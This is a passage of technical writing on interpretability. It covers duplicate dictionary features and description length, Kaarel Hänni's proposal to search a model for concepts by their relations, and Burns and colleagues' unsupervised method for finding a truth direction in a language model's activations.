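Large dictionaries have far more encoder vectors than the residual stream has dimensions. If these vectors span the whole space, two features $f$ and $g$ with identical outgoing links must have $d_f = d_g$, because $d_f - d_g$ is perpendicular to every encoder vector and only the zero vector can be. By the same argument, identical incoming links make the encoder vectors equal. If the constants also match, the two features are always equally active and have the same effect, so they are duplicates and a description loses nothing by treating them as one. The argument is weaker in the last layer, because only $W_U$ reads the features there directly, and two decoder vectors can differ in directions that $W_U$ maps to nearly zero.

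Short descriptions are a bigger practical problem than exact duplicates. In a dictionary with 16,384 features, descriptions need at least 14 yes-or-no clauses to distinguish every feature, since $2^{14} = 16{,}384$. Ten clauses allow only 1,024 descriptions, so an average of 16 features would share each one. Adding exact link strengths would separate features that share a description, but would make the descriptions harder to read and more dependent on one dictionary.

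### Searching for a concept by its relations

In a post on the forum LessWrong written for a team of researchers, Kaarel Hänni proposes writing the description before finding the features, the reverse of the order used so far. The researcher writes down the relations that a concept should satisfy, then searches the model for features that satisfy them. Hänni compares this to Ramsey's method. Given the toy theory "Electrons have charge. Things with charge tickle you. Electrons cause lightning," we should choose the meanings of "electron" and "charge" that make these statements true as often as possible.

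Hänni points out that some convoluted meaning will probably always fit, which is a version of Newman's problem. The post suggests searching only among the features that a trained model has learned, on the assumption that many of them are reasonable concepts. This again appeals to natural relations, using training to determine what is natural. The post describes possible experiments, none of which the team had yet run.

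Its main example is an existing method for finding truth in a language model, which Collin Burns, Haotian Ye, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt published in 2022. The method takes questions and appends "Yes" to one copy and "No" to the other. It then looks for a direction in the activations that gives the two copies values $p^+$ and $p^-$ between 0 and 1, and minimizes

$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

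The first term requires the values to add up to 1, since exactly one answer is true. The second requires one of them to be close to 0, which rules out giving both a value of ½. The search used no information about which answers were correct, but it found a direction that correlates well with the truth.

In a footnote, Hänni points out a much simpler feature that satisfies both requirements. A feature for "the text ends with *Yes*" has $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ for every question, so it gets a perfect score of zero. Burns and colleagues excluded this unwanted solution by subtracting the average activation of texts ending in "Yes" from the activation of each such text, and doing the same for "No", but they had to recognize the solution first. Hänni expects a similar problem in searches for a model's preferences, because the expected value of any quantity satisfies the usual axioms.

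The two requirements cover only how a feature's values on different texts relate to each other, not what causes those values. Hänni wonders whether a feature for "planet" should also have the right connections to the features for "star" and "gravity" in the model's computation. In the truth example, links to tokens could help tell the two features apart, because a feature for the final word should get most of its input from the token "Yes" whatever the question, while a feature for truth should also depend on the question.

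A feature that tracks falsehood is harder to exclude. If a feature with values $p$ has a score of zero, so does one with values $1-p$, which is high for false answers and low for true ones. These requirements can't distinguish the two, for the same reason that $f_1$ and $g$ were indistinguishable. Adding more logical rules may not help if each rule has a counterpart for falsehood. A single labelled example, such as the information that "2 + 2 = 4" is true, does help because it fixes a value that swapping true and false would reverse.
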